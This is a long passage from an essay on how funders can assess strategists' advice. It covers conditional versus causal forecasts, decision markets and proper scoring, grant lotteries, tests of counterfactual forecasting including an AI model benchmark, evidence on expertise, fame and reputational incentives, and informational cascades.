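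When people can't observe what would have happened otherwise, they tend to assume an outcome that suits them. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) describes asking experts in the early 1990s whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives thought it probably would, and liberals thought it probably wouldn't. The answers tracked ideology so closely that the question could have been used to measure it. Tetlock compares this to running experiments where you always get to invent the control group's data. A strategist who explains how much worse off the field would have been without their advice is also inventing that data, even if they sincerely believe the explanation.

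### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some condition holds. For example, a strategist might say that if funders move half their malaria money to new types of drug, there is a 50% chance of a new drug by 2036. Anyone can score this forecast if the funders do move the money. But even an accurate forecast doesn't show that moving the money would help, because the chance might have been the same without the move.

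Suppose there is a 50% chance that some laboratory already has a promising compound. If it does, word gets around and funders move their money with probability 80%. If it doesn't, they move it with probability 20%. Suppose also that a new drug arrives by 2036 with probability 60% if the compound exists and 10% if it doesn't, whatever the funders do. Then

P(drug | money moves) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

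P(drug | money stays) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

The chance of a drug is 35% whichever way someone forces the decision. Okello, the imaginary malaria researcher, could still state both numbers, score well on many questions like this, and seem to have shown that moving the money adds 30 percentage points. The numbers differ because the money moved when prospects were already good.

The bias can also hide a real benefit. Towns on low ground are the ones that build flood barriers, so towns with barriers may flood more often than towns without them, even if every barrier helps.

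The usual notation for the causal quantity is P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone sets X from outside. It equals P(Y | X) when nothing that influences the choice of X also influences Y by another route. A funder who wants the causal number should ask for it directly. For instance, the funder could ask Okello how likely a new drug would be if a coin toss had moved the money. If the answer is lower than the ordinary conditional forecast, Okello thinks part of the apparent benefit comes from the circumstances in which funders would act. However, nobody can score the answer unless a coin toss actually decides whether the money moves.

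### Decision markets

In a decision market, people bet on how each option would turn out if it were chosen. The decision-maker uses the prices to pick an option, then cancels the bets on the others. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the idea in the 1990s. Such a market is meant to draw advice from people who know more than the decision-maker, but cancelling bets gives them a reason to lie, even under a proper scoring rule, which would otherwise reward honesty.

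Scoring an adviser only on the project that gets funded can reward a false forecast. Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects and will choose whichever the adviser rates higher. The adviser privately gives project A a 60% chance of success and project B a 10% chance, and receives a Brier penalty on the funded project only. An honest forecast of p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p). If the adviser is honest about both projects, the funder picks A and the expected penalty is 0.24. If the adviser instead rates A at 5% and B at 10%, the funder picks B and the expected penalty is only 0.09. Nobody checks the false forecast about A, because A is not funded.

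So the adviser does best by getting the better project rejected, because the failure of a bad one is easier to predict. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) explain in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that the standard fix is to give every option some chance of being chosen. This isn't enough by itself. If the funder picks the higher-rated project nine times in ten and the lower-rated one the rest of the time, the honest adviser expects a penalty of 0.225, and the liar expects about 0.135.

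The funder must also divide each penalty by the chance that the project had of being chosen. A project chosen nine times in ten then counts 1.11 times, and one chosen one time in ten counts tenfold. If option i has chance πᵢ and an expected penalty of Sᵢ when scored, the adviser's total expected penalty is

Σ πᵢ × (Sᵢ / πᵢ) = Σ Sᵢ

The chances cancel, so the adviser can't gain by influencing the choice and might as well be honest about every option. In the example, the penalty is now 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 for honesty and about 0.63 for the lie.

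Random choice also removes the problem with conditional forecasts, because a hidden compound can then affect which project gets funded only through forecasts that everyone has already seen.

The drawback is that the funder must sometimes choose the option the advice rates as worse. Here, choosing B one time in ten loses 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.05 successes per decision, or one success in every twenty decisions. Choosing B one time in a hundred would lose only one success in every two hundred decisions. But if B was then chosen and succeeded, the adviser's penalty of 0.81 would be multiplied by a hundred, to 81, which few advisers would accept. If the funder pays rewards instead of charging penalties, the funder carries the risk. Wang and Pfeiffer give both the highly variable rewards and the funder's large worst-case losses as reasons to look for another method.

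Their alternative is a version of proxy scoring. The funder forms a private impression of one of the projects, and advisers forecast that impression instead of the outcome. Suppose the funder's impression is right two times in three. An adviser who gives a project probability p of success should give a favourable impression the probability

p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 1/3 = (1 + p)/3

which is 53% for A and 37% for B. The funder can work backwards to p and always choose the better project, because the score no longer depends on which one gets the money. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, software agents trained this way did about as well as a calculation that used everybody's information. However, the method requires the funder's impression to be independent of the advisers' once the truth is fixed. A funder who formed it by reading Okello's essays would be paying Okello to predict Okello's own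 influence.

### Where a funder could randomise

Some funders already award grants partly by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013 to choose among eligible applications for its small exploratory grants. The council didn't introduce the lottery to test advice, but a lottery like this could do so with little extra work, because the applicants who lose show what tends to happen without the grant.

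A funder could ask Okello to mark the applications that would benefit most from a grant, keep the list sealed, award the grants by lottery, and compare winners with losers some years later. This works best when there are many small decisions and the options are close enough that choosing at random does little harm. It still takes many applications. If 20% of projects succeed without a grant and 40% with one, the funder needs about 80 winners and 80 losers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that grants help the applications Okello marked more than they help the rest takes about four times as many, even if that difference is also 20 percentage points.

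(Losers can also read what the winners publish, which makes the grants look less useful than they were.)

One compromise is to exclude poor proposals from the lottery. This keeps the funder from wasting money on them, but it brings back the original incentive near the cutoff, because an adviser can keep a good project out of the draw by giving it a low enough forecast.

None of this helps much with the largest strategic choices, because a field has only one overall direction at a time, just as Ade has only one Thames. A funder can learn something about the parts of a strategy by randomising which towns get a new flood-warning system first, or which laboratories get money this year. But randomising doesn't make slow outcomes arrive sooner.

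### What climate scientists do instead

Climate scientists can't rerun the twentieth century with different emissions, but they have a good way to score a projection when actual emissions didn't quite match the ones it assumed. A projection combines a guess about how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people will emit with a model of how the planet will respond. Economists and politicians are as well placed as physicists to guess emissions, so it would be odd to judge the physics by that guess.

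In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later measurements. In a direct comparison, 10 of the 17 were consistent with the warming that occurred.

They then corrected for the projections' mistaken assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate. The common measure of these influences is forcing, the change in the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses, in watts per square metre. For each projection they compared the ratio

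warming / change in forcing

with the same ratio in the observations. Suppose a projection expected forcing to rise by 1.5 units and temperature by 0.75°C, but forcing rose by 1.0 and temperature by 0.5°C. The projected warming was 50% too high, yet the ratio is 0.5 in both cases, so the model had the planet's response right. After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

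The best-known example is a projection that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. Its middle scenario had roughly 50% more warming than later occurred, partly because it assumed higher emissions of methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) than actually followed. Other scientists' warnings about the ozone layer had led governments to agree to a treaty that sharply cut CFCs, which made the 1988 forecast look worse.

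An assessor can apply the method to strategists by correcting their forecasts for actual spending. If Okello forecast a new drug by 2036 on the assumption that funders would spend $500 million a year, and they spent $100 million, missing that date is weak evidence that Okello misunderstood drug development. The correction can also count against an adviser who got the date right by luck, by showing that they overestimated the spending and underestimated what each dollar would achieve.

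But Hausfather and colleagues could measure forcing independently, and physicists broadly agree on how it relates to temperature. Most fields have no such quantity, and "the conditions I assumed didn't hold" is also the standard excuse for a failed prediction. The excuse deserves credit only if the adviser named the conditions beforehand, along with how much each one mattered. (Even a successful correction only tests the model on the path that the world took. Its account of a world with much lower emissions remains a calculation, though we have more reason to believe it.)

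### Two histories of the same question

One strategic question with plenty of historical evidence is whether governments should pay for basic research, which is done without an application in mind. In the 1960s, two US agencies sponsored studies of that evidence and got opposite answers.

In Project Hindsight, the Department of Defense compared each of 20 weapon systems with the older equipment it replaced. Teams of scientists and engineers looked for the pieces of research and development, which they called events, that explained the improvement. Sherwin and Isenson summarized the results in *Science* in 1967. About 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science, and nearly all the science had a practical purpose.

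The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, then commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. It traced five innovations to their origins.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 weapon systems | 5 innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video recorder |
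| How far back it looked | About 20 years | 50 years or more |
| Events found | 710 | 341 |
| Share from research with no application in mind | 0.3% | About 70% |

Most of the disagreement comes from how far back each study went. TRACES found that basic research was most active 20 to 30 years before an innovation, and that about 90% of it was finished ten years before. A study that goes back only 20 years will miss most of that research. Sherwin and Isenson accepted that undirected science had been immensely valuable over fifty years or more, so the two studies contradict each other less than you would think from their headline figures.

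The choice of cases matters too. A new radar set improves on an old one mostly through better engineering, and comparing it with its predecessor removes whatever science they share. The electron microscope depended on fairly recent physics, so any history of it will be full of physicists. Someone who knew which cases and time span each study had chosen could have guessed the result without reading further. (Each conclusion also suited the agency that paid for it.)

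Neither study estimated what would have happened without the events it traced. An event that contributed to an innovation may have been unnecessary, since another laboratory might have made the same discovery a year later. Both studies also started from successes, so they didn't count the research that led nowhere. Basic research that produced 70% of the useful events would still be a poor investment if it had received 95% of the money. A strategist who supports advice with a list of past breakthroughs has usually made the same mistakes. Readers can test such advice by asking how many similar efforts failed and what happened in places that didn't try them.

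Historical explanations can be partly tested. *Predicting The Past* (2026) proposes that scholars predict what missing evidence would show if it became public, so that others can check. For example, a scholar who thinks a company abandoned a promising drug because funders lost interest could predict what the company's internal minutes will show before they become public. A correct prediction wouldn't prove that more funding would have saved the drug, but it would be harder to fake than a plausible story told afterwards.

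### Simulated worlds

In a simulation, researchers can go back and try the alternative. IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind the forecasting tournament described earlier, did this in a programme called FOCUS. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that the agency was motivated by a problem with the reviews organisations hold after a failure. These reviews draw lessons about what would have worked, but there was little evidence that the lessons were usually right.

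Tetlock, who led a team in the programme, described it in a 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Forecasters read a report of a game of *Civilization V*, a strategy game about competing empires, which AI players had played to the end. They then predicted how the game would have gone if something had been different at, say, turn 100. The organisers could check the predictions by rerunning the game with that change. The forecasting teams weren't allowed to rerun it, because intelligence analysts can't rerun history.

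Some people who knew the game very well made poor forecasts, while others who knew little about it but applied simple statistical rules did reasonably well. Tetlock had expected skill at the game to help forecasters more than it did. This result is a reason not to assume that a successful practitioner also knows what would have happened otherwise.

FOCUS also bears on a question Tetlock raised in his 2015 class. If some forecasters correctly predicted that invading Iraq would lead to sectarian conflict, should we trust them more about what would have happened without an invasion? Tetlock thought their success should carry some weight. The political scientist Robert Axelrod answered that skill should carry over between two questions about Iraqi politics, but not necessarily between questions that require different knowledge.

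Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) published one of the programme's few numerical results in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*. Participants in teams of three spent 12 hours over six days on one of five simulations and answered 18 counterfactual questions. The researchers then weighted the members' forecasts in different ways and compared each method's error with that of a plain average.

| How the team's forecasts were combined | Change in error (negative is better) |
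|---|---|
| Including each person's earlier forecasts as well as the final ones | −0.0066 |
| More weight to those who followed the set procedure | −0.0052 |
| More weight to those who did better in training | −0.0007 |
| More weight to those more accurate about what did happen | +0.0019 |
| More weight to those whose teammates had confidence in them | +0.0034 |

Giving more weight to people who were right about what actually happened made the counterfactual forecasts slightly worse, and trusting the teammates' favourites made them worse still. The differences are tiny, and weighting can't help much in teams of three, so I wouldn't conclude that accuracy on real outcomes is useless. But the results don't show the large benefit an assessor would hope for. IARPA says that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, though its summary gives no accuracy figures.

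### Forecasting a change to the game

The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a similar test, mainly for AI language models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), released in June, uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the *Civilization* series. Forecasters read a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and predict outcomes such as how many cities an empire will have at turn 240. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, and let the copy run. They tried two changes, switching an empire's government to a republic and giving its treasury 500 gold.

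All nine models in the main comparison made forecasts closer to the result in the altered game when they knew about the change. The improvement was 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The models answered questions about the turn-60 report almost perfectly, so their errors came mainly from forecasting and not from misreading.

A further check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, is harder to interpret. Its Brier score was 0.169 without any condition and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing. With the real switch to a republic, it rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues infer that the model was responding to the change itself rather than to the word "if". That seems right, but the model did worse with the switch than if it had answered 50% to everything, which would have scored 0.25.

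Ten people also tried a version without interventions, answering 24 questions about two games. Their average individual error was 0.171, and their combined forecast had an error of 0.154. Giving every possible answer equal probability had an error of 0.152, so the group did no better than someone who hadn't read the report. Lee and colleagues treat this as a check that people can do the task, not as a fair measure of human ability. They also call the intervention tests demonstrations, and warn that skill against Freeciv's fixed rules and simple computer players may not transfer to a world where people adapt.

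Another weakness of the June version was that it resolved each question on a single run of the game. The game involves a good deal of luck, so an altered run and an unaltered run could differ for reasons unrelated to the change. In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a larger version that replays each situation 1,000 times, so each forecast is compared with something close to the true probability. It also adds a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. Models predict new infections if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population receives a vaccine on day 21.

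All 23 models with complete answers did much better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, with an average error of about 0.7 against 2.86. But for the same epidemics without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of textbook equations applied to the same report.

The November test also included ordinary conditional questions about Freeciv, in which the models were given one true fact about a later turn and could revise their forecasts. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five points, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often revised by the wrong amount, and on average the revised forecasts were no more accurate than the originals.

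A strategist can easily have the same problem. Most people in malaria research would agree that more money makes a new drug more likely, and they'd be right about the direction. But Okello's advice to move half the field's effort depends on the size of the effect, because a gain of two percentage points might not justify taking the money from today's patients, while a gain of thirty probably would. A funder could give Okello the vaccine questions and score the answers the same day. The score would show how well Okello predicts the size of an effect when the report supplies the rules of the epidemic, but strategists in a real field may still disagree about the rules.

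## What fame, seniority and research success show about judgment

Few strategists have ever taken a test like that. A funder may know only that Okello is a famous professor with thirty years in malaria research and several important discoveries, and have to guess from this how good Okello's advice is. Okello's reputation must reflect something, since people don't become prominent entirely by accident, but it may reflect research skill or confidence more than judgement of where a field should go.

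### Famous political experts

The best-known evidence on fame comes from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts over almost twenty years, according to Begley in *Why pundits get things wrong*. On a typical question, an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election.

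Most of the experts in Tetlock's study of political forecasting had doctorates, and they averaged twelve years' experience. According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, their forecasts were barely more accurate than giving three possible outcomes equal probability, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. The experts did far better than a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates, but those with more experience were no more accurate than other experts, and experts were no more accurate when answering questions about their own subject.

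*Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's review for The New Yorker, quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues far from the limelight. Popular accounts often go further and claim that the most famous experts were the least accurate. Begley calls fame the best predictor of accuracy, with more famous experts being less accurate. Overconfidence makes a Brier score worse, but an overconfident person may still be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

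When a celebrated expert calls an event nearly certain, a listener can also recover much of the accuracy lost to overconfidence by assuming a lower probability. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's radio show, that when his experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. Adviser A made the same error in the earlier ten-event example.

The link between fame and overconfidence was probably modest as well. Tetlock found that experts who argued in an "on the one hand, on the other hand" style were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). If this style were the only thing connecting fame to overconfidence, their correlation would be 0.37 × 0.28, or about 0.10.

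Tetlock thinks the influence runs in both directions, because confident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention. In the radio interview, he imagined a producer choosing an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia over one who thinks things will probably stay as they are. The finding may not apply to chemists, who become famous in other ways. It is more worrying for strategists, because their reputations also depend on an audience.

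Style of thinking is more useful than fame to an assessor who has no record to score, since it shows in a person's essays. Tetlock called experts who organised everything around one big idea hedgehogs, and those who drew on many smaller ideas foxes. The foxes were more accurate. When events surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that their earlier probabilities implied they should, and hedgehogs by about 19%. (Hedgehogs do make more than their share of spectacularly far-sighted predictions, as Tetlock said in WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, but their overall records are worse. Denrell found much the same among economists.)

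The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had asked controversial questions, so the results don't show that experts are overconfident about their field's core findings. This is a fair defence of experts in general, but it doesn't help strategists much, because strategic questions are nearly always controversial.

### Senior economists

Experts might do better at predicting something closer to their daily work. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics to forecast the results of an experiment in which people scored points by alternately pressing the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes. Its 18 conditions offered different rewards and encouragements, such as payment for points, delayed payment, or hearing how others had done. The forecasters, who included 213 academic economists according to *Simple models predict behavior at least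 as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), saw the results of three conditions and predicted the other fifteen.

None of the academics' citations, rank, field or experience with the setting correlated with accuracy. As a group, the experts came closer to the results than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the conditions by effectiveness.

A funder would care a lot about the order. Suppose three treatments produce 1,500, 1,900 and 2,000 points. Someone who predicts 1,550, 2,000 and 1,900 is never off by more than 100 points but picks the wrong winner, while someone who predicts 1,000, 1,300 and 1,400 is off by at least 500 each time and picks the right one. The experts' advantage was in getting close to the true values, which matters less for strategic advice than getting the order right, because such advice is mostly a ranking of options.

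*Simple models* reused these forecasts along with data from other experiments, and its title states its conclusion. Some of the other experiments tested nudges meant to change people's behaviour, and for these, one of the simple models just predicted that no nudge would have any effect.

These studies mostly compare experts with one another, which limits what we can infer. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores most, although it is a large part of why they are professionals. Similarly, the qualities needed to become an economics professor may well help with forecasting, even if the most cited professors forecast no better than the rest.

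### A famous name on the page

Reputation also affects how people judge the arguments themselves. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Nobel and novice* with a finance paper by two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations. Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same university with 42 citations. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The cleanest comparison is among 313 reviewers who accepted an invitation that named no author and then received the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

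| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

The odds that a reviewer would let the paper through were about six and a half times as high under Smith's name as under Inoua's. Reviewers could defend some of this difference, since a laureate may be less likely to have made mistakes that don't show on the page. But Smith's name also raised the marks for things reviewers could check for themselves, including whether the data supported the conclusions and the figures and tables were suitable.

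The experiment used only one paper and one pair of authors, and nobody knows how good the paper was, so it can't show which group of reviewers was most accurate. The researchers also couldn't rule out prejudice about race or origin, according to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, a news report. Smith is a white American and Inoua is a dark-skinned citizen of Niger. Such prejudice might explain some of the penalty for Inoua's name, but it less easily explains why the paper did so much better with Smith's name than with no name.

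An assessor risks counting one reputation twice. Suppose a funder thinks, because of Okello's career, that the odds are 2 to 1 that Okello's advice is sound, and then reads Okello's essay. If the essay had been anonymous, the funder would have multiplied the odds by 1.5, to 3 to 1. Because it carries Okello's name, the same argument seems much stronger, and the funder multiplies the odds by 4, to 8 to 1. The career has now raised the estimate at both steps. To avoid this, the funder can have an outsider read the essay without the name, which is also how coders should read old forecasts.

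### After a star dies

Famous people might also discourage others from disagreeing with them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looks for signs of this in the life sciences. It compares the small subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, while still active in research, with similar subfields whose stars had lived.

After a star scientist died, the number of papers in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years the increase had made up for the decline. The new work was often important, at least as measured by later citations. The number of outsiders' papers that ended up among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter didn't rise. The outsiders worked on mainstream topics in the subfield but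 mostly didn't build on the star's papers.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their power over grants or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure. Fewer newcomers arrived, though, in subfields where the star's collaborators could limit access to money or publication.

The study shows why a lack of public criticism is weak evidence that a prominent person is right. The likely critics may be working on something else. It doesn't show that the stars had poor judgement. The newcomers would presumably have done something useful elsewhere, and a subfield may benefit from a change of direction even when the old one was good. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as mathematics or particle physics. A small field with one dominant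 strategist might show a larger effect or none.

### Where expertise helped

Other evidence is more favorable to experts. Nuclear proliferation specialists made better 25-year forecasts than generalists, senior Canadian analysts separated likely from unlikely events a little better than junior ones, and specialists gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to the AI advances that occurred. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock rejects the idea that his work shows subject experts to be useless.

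Feedback explains part of the difference, as Kahneman and Klein would expect. The Canadian analysts had managers who questioned them and outcomes that arrived within about a year. Most political commentators have no such routine.

The nuclear specialists had little feedback, since countries rarely acquire nuclear weapons. Their advantage probably came from knowing relevant facts, such as which governments had the materials and the motive. These facts can remain informative for a long time because a weapons programme takes years. Specialists may have had no advantage in predicting border changes because no comparable facts narrow down which borders will move.

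So a strategist's expertise should count for more on some claims than on others. Okello has watched many drugs go through trials and can probably judge well how long a new one will take. The advice also depends on how donors will respond and on how much people in 2040 matter compared with today's patients. Even a very good laboratory scientist learns very little about either from that work.

### From good research to good strategy

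Neel Nanda made a similar argument about AI safety in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* (2025), using himself as the example. Nanda is a prominent researcher in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how AI systems produce their answers by examining what happens inside them. After his talks, people ask whether this research will make AI safe, or whether any of it matters if some companies don't take safety seriously. He tries to answer, but thinks people give his answers far too much weight.

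Nanda's main reason is again feedback. He thinks some researchers do well because experiments keep correcting them, and would do much worse on strategic questions, where they get little feedback. Strategy also requires knowledge that nobody tests when choosing researchers. For instance, a strategist needs some idea of which companies will lead, whether governments will step in, and how much extra cost developers will accept for safety.

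Nanda calls research success "weak evidence" of good strategic judgement in his summary, and "moderate evidence, but far from sufficient" in the body of the essay. To illustrate what these descriptions might mean, suppose a field has 1,000 people, and that research success and strategic judgement both follow a bell curve. We can then ask how many of the ten most successful researchers are among the 100 best strategists.

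| Correlation between research success and strategic judgement | Top ten researchers who are among the 100 best strategists |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 6 or 7 |

If the correlation is 0.3, a top researcher is three times as likely as a random colleague to be a top strategist, but still probably isn't one. A funder who listened only to the ten famous researchers would miss 97 of the 100 best strategists. Nobody has measured the real correlation. The studies of political experts and economists suggest it could be low, but they tested forecasting rather than strategy.

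Research success may be stronger evidence of good judgment for some researchers than for others. Nanda accepts that ground-breaking work is better evidence than a list of solid papers, especially if the person has done it more than once. But he thinks it shows an ability to pursue ambitious research goals, not necessarily an ability to identify which goals will matter. This seems slightly too strict. A researcher who has repeatedly chosen a neglected problem that turned out to be important has made several small strategic decisions and seen the results. An assessor could therefore look at which problems a researcher chose and when, including the ones that came to nothing.

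One reply to Nanda is that the people asking these questions understand what his skills are. Journalists ask film stars about world politics without thinking that actors learn about it through their work. Audiences may want to hear what people inside the leading companies are thinking, or just to meet somebody important. They may also want to coordinate. For example, a student choosing a topic has good reason to find out what Okello thinks, even if it's wrong, because Okello's opinion affects which laboratories will have money next year.

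These are good reasons to ask Okello, but not to believe the answer. A student who joins Okello's programme for the funding looks just like one who found the argument convincing. Once enough students have joined for the funding, the field seems to agree with Okello, and newcomers may treat that agreement as evidence. It would help if each student separately estimated the probability that the field will move towards new drugs and the probability that it should.

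### How reputation changes what advisers say

Advisers know that people are judging them, and this can change their advice. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who invest one after another and care how able they look to future employers. Under some conditions, a manager copies the previous one and ignores private information that points the other way. In the model, able managers tend to notice the same things, so disagreeing with a colleague can look like a sign of low ability. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers in this model would usually have reason to copy even if able managers did not tend to notice the same things.

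Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, use one framework to study forecasters who want both to look well informed and to beat their rivals. The two motives can push a forecast in opposite directions.

The wish to look well informed can push a forecaster toward the consensus. Suppose the field expects a new malaria drug in 10 years, and Okello has private evidence that points to 4. If the evidence deserves as much weight as the field's view, Okello's honest forecast is 7. An audience that expects honesty can work back from 7 to 4, and will later judge Okello's evidence by how close 4 was to the truth. But Okello expects the truth to be about 7, and so would prefer the audience to think that the evidence pointed to 7. Okello therefore forecasts 8.5, halfway between 10 and 7, which the audience will read as an honest forecast based on such evidence.

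If the audience realises this, it will stop taking the number at face value, and Okello may be able to get across only a rough message, such as "sooner than most people think". This kind of pressure could have caused some of the vagueness that annoyed Sherman Kent.

Suppose that 100 commentators are competing for attention, and that those who predict an event correctly will share it equally. They all think outcome A has a 70% chance and outcome B has a 30% chance. If 99 of them predict A, the last one can expect 0.7% of the attention by joining them, or 30% by predicting B, more than forty times as much. B stays more attractive until about 30 people are predicting it, even though they all consider it unlikely.

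The incentives in these examples depend on how the audience gives out rewards, not on anyone's age. Established advisers may often stay near the consensus while newcomers exaggerate, since a newcomer has more to gain from being noticed. But *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) describes conditions that produce nearly the reverse, in which fund managers with good reputations pay to gather their own information and those with poor reputations copy others. So it's better to ask what a particular adviser stands to gain. A professor may have reason to sound moderate when trying to stay on a government committee and dramatic when promoting a book.

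Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the wish to look well informed in a laboratory. Participants reported private information to evaluators, who then compared the reports with what turned out to be true. As the theory predicts, people were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain. (They also behaved in two ways that the theory does not predict.)

Advisers have the strongest reason to hide contrary evidence when their field is most confident. Suppose an adviser's evidence is right 70% of the time, and it points to B. If A and B seemed equally likely beforehand, B now has a 70% chance of being correct, so an honest report will probably make the adviser look good. If everyone already gave A a 90% chance, A still has a 79% chance, and an honest report of B will probably look like a mistake.

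An adviser can also keep a mistaken prediction from being tested by getting an option rejected, as in the decision markets described earlier. In *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, Camara and Dupuis model experts whose predictions affect how much the public later learns about the outcome, and therefore how well others can check them. An adviser may have no known mistakes because they spent their career advising people to wait.

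An assessor can reduce these pressures by asking for advice privately, before the adviser has heard what others will say, and by asking for the adviser's independent impression as well as the final forecast. In the example, Okello could then say "my evidence points to 4 years, but allowing for what others think I'd say 7", and would have less reason to say 8.5.

### What to use a reputation for

A funder with a hundred essays to read can reasonably choose most of the first ten by the writers' research reputation. Picking the rest of the ten at random would be wise, since most of the good strategists may be people the funder has never heard of. Reputation is also a good reason to trust what researchers report about their own experiments. Nanda adds that it makes sense to defer to experienced researchers about what people in the field believe.

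Prominent people can also be useful to those who don't trust their forecasts. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts were very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. A funder can use a good question from Okello even if Okello answers it wrongly.

Some signs suggest that people are giving a reputation more weight than this. One is that the funder would have rejected the same essay from a student. Another is that people quote Okello on what governments will do as readily as on how drugs work. Perhaps the clearest is that Okello's supporters, when asked why half the money should move, can say only that Okello recommends it. If they can't say that resistance is spreading or that new drugs take a long time to develop, they don't know what would have to be false for the advice to be wrong.

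## Counting opinions that are not independent

Okello's supporters may also argue that the money should move because nearly everyone in the field agrees. Suppose a funder asks twenty malaria researchers whether half the effort should go to new types of drug, and all twenty say yes. If each had studied the question separately and got such questions right 70% of the time, their agreement would favour the move by about 23 million to 1. But if most had followed the first two to decide, the same twenty answers would favour it by only about 3 to 1.

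### How private evidence stops reaching the group

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, explain how sensible people can end up in the second situation. In an informational cascade, people follow those ahead of them whatever their own evidence suggests. In the simplest version of the model, people decide one at a time whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has private evidence that points the right way with probability p, and sees what earlier people chose but not why.

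Suppose p is 70%, and four researchers decide in turn whether to move to new drugs. In this example, moving is a mistake.

- Farah goes first and has only her own evidence. It happens to favour moving, so she moves.
- Gus works out from Farah's choice what her evidence must have been. His own evidence also favours moving, so he moves. (If it had pointed the other way, the two would have cancelled out, and in the model he would have tossed a coin.)
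- Hana's evidence is against moving, but she has seen two people move. Even allowing for the chance that Gus tossed a coin, the odds favour moving by 1.3 to 1, so she moves as well.
- Ivo realises that Hana would have moved whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her choice. That puts him in exactly her position, and he moves too.

The group gets no new private evidence from Hana, the third person, or anyone after her. An observer who has seen Farah and Gus move should put the odds at about 3 to 1 in favour, and those odds should stay the same even once a thousand more people have moved.

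If Farah and Gus had made different choices, Hana would have been back in Farah's position, and the cascade would have started later. The chance that the group eventually settles on the right answer is

p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

which is 75% when p is 70%. A line of any length therefore does only slightly better than Farah would have done alone. By comparison, a majority vote of 21 people who each went by their own evidence would be right 97% of the time.

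In Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), a hundred people arrive one by one at two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence for B, but the one person with evidence for A arrives first and goes in. The second person's evidence cancels out the first's, which leaves only the initial preference for A, so she goes in as well. Everyone else does the same. If the second person had followed her own evidence, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. Her choice was reasonable from her own point of view, but it harmed the people behind her, and Banerjee calls this harm a "herd externality".

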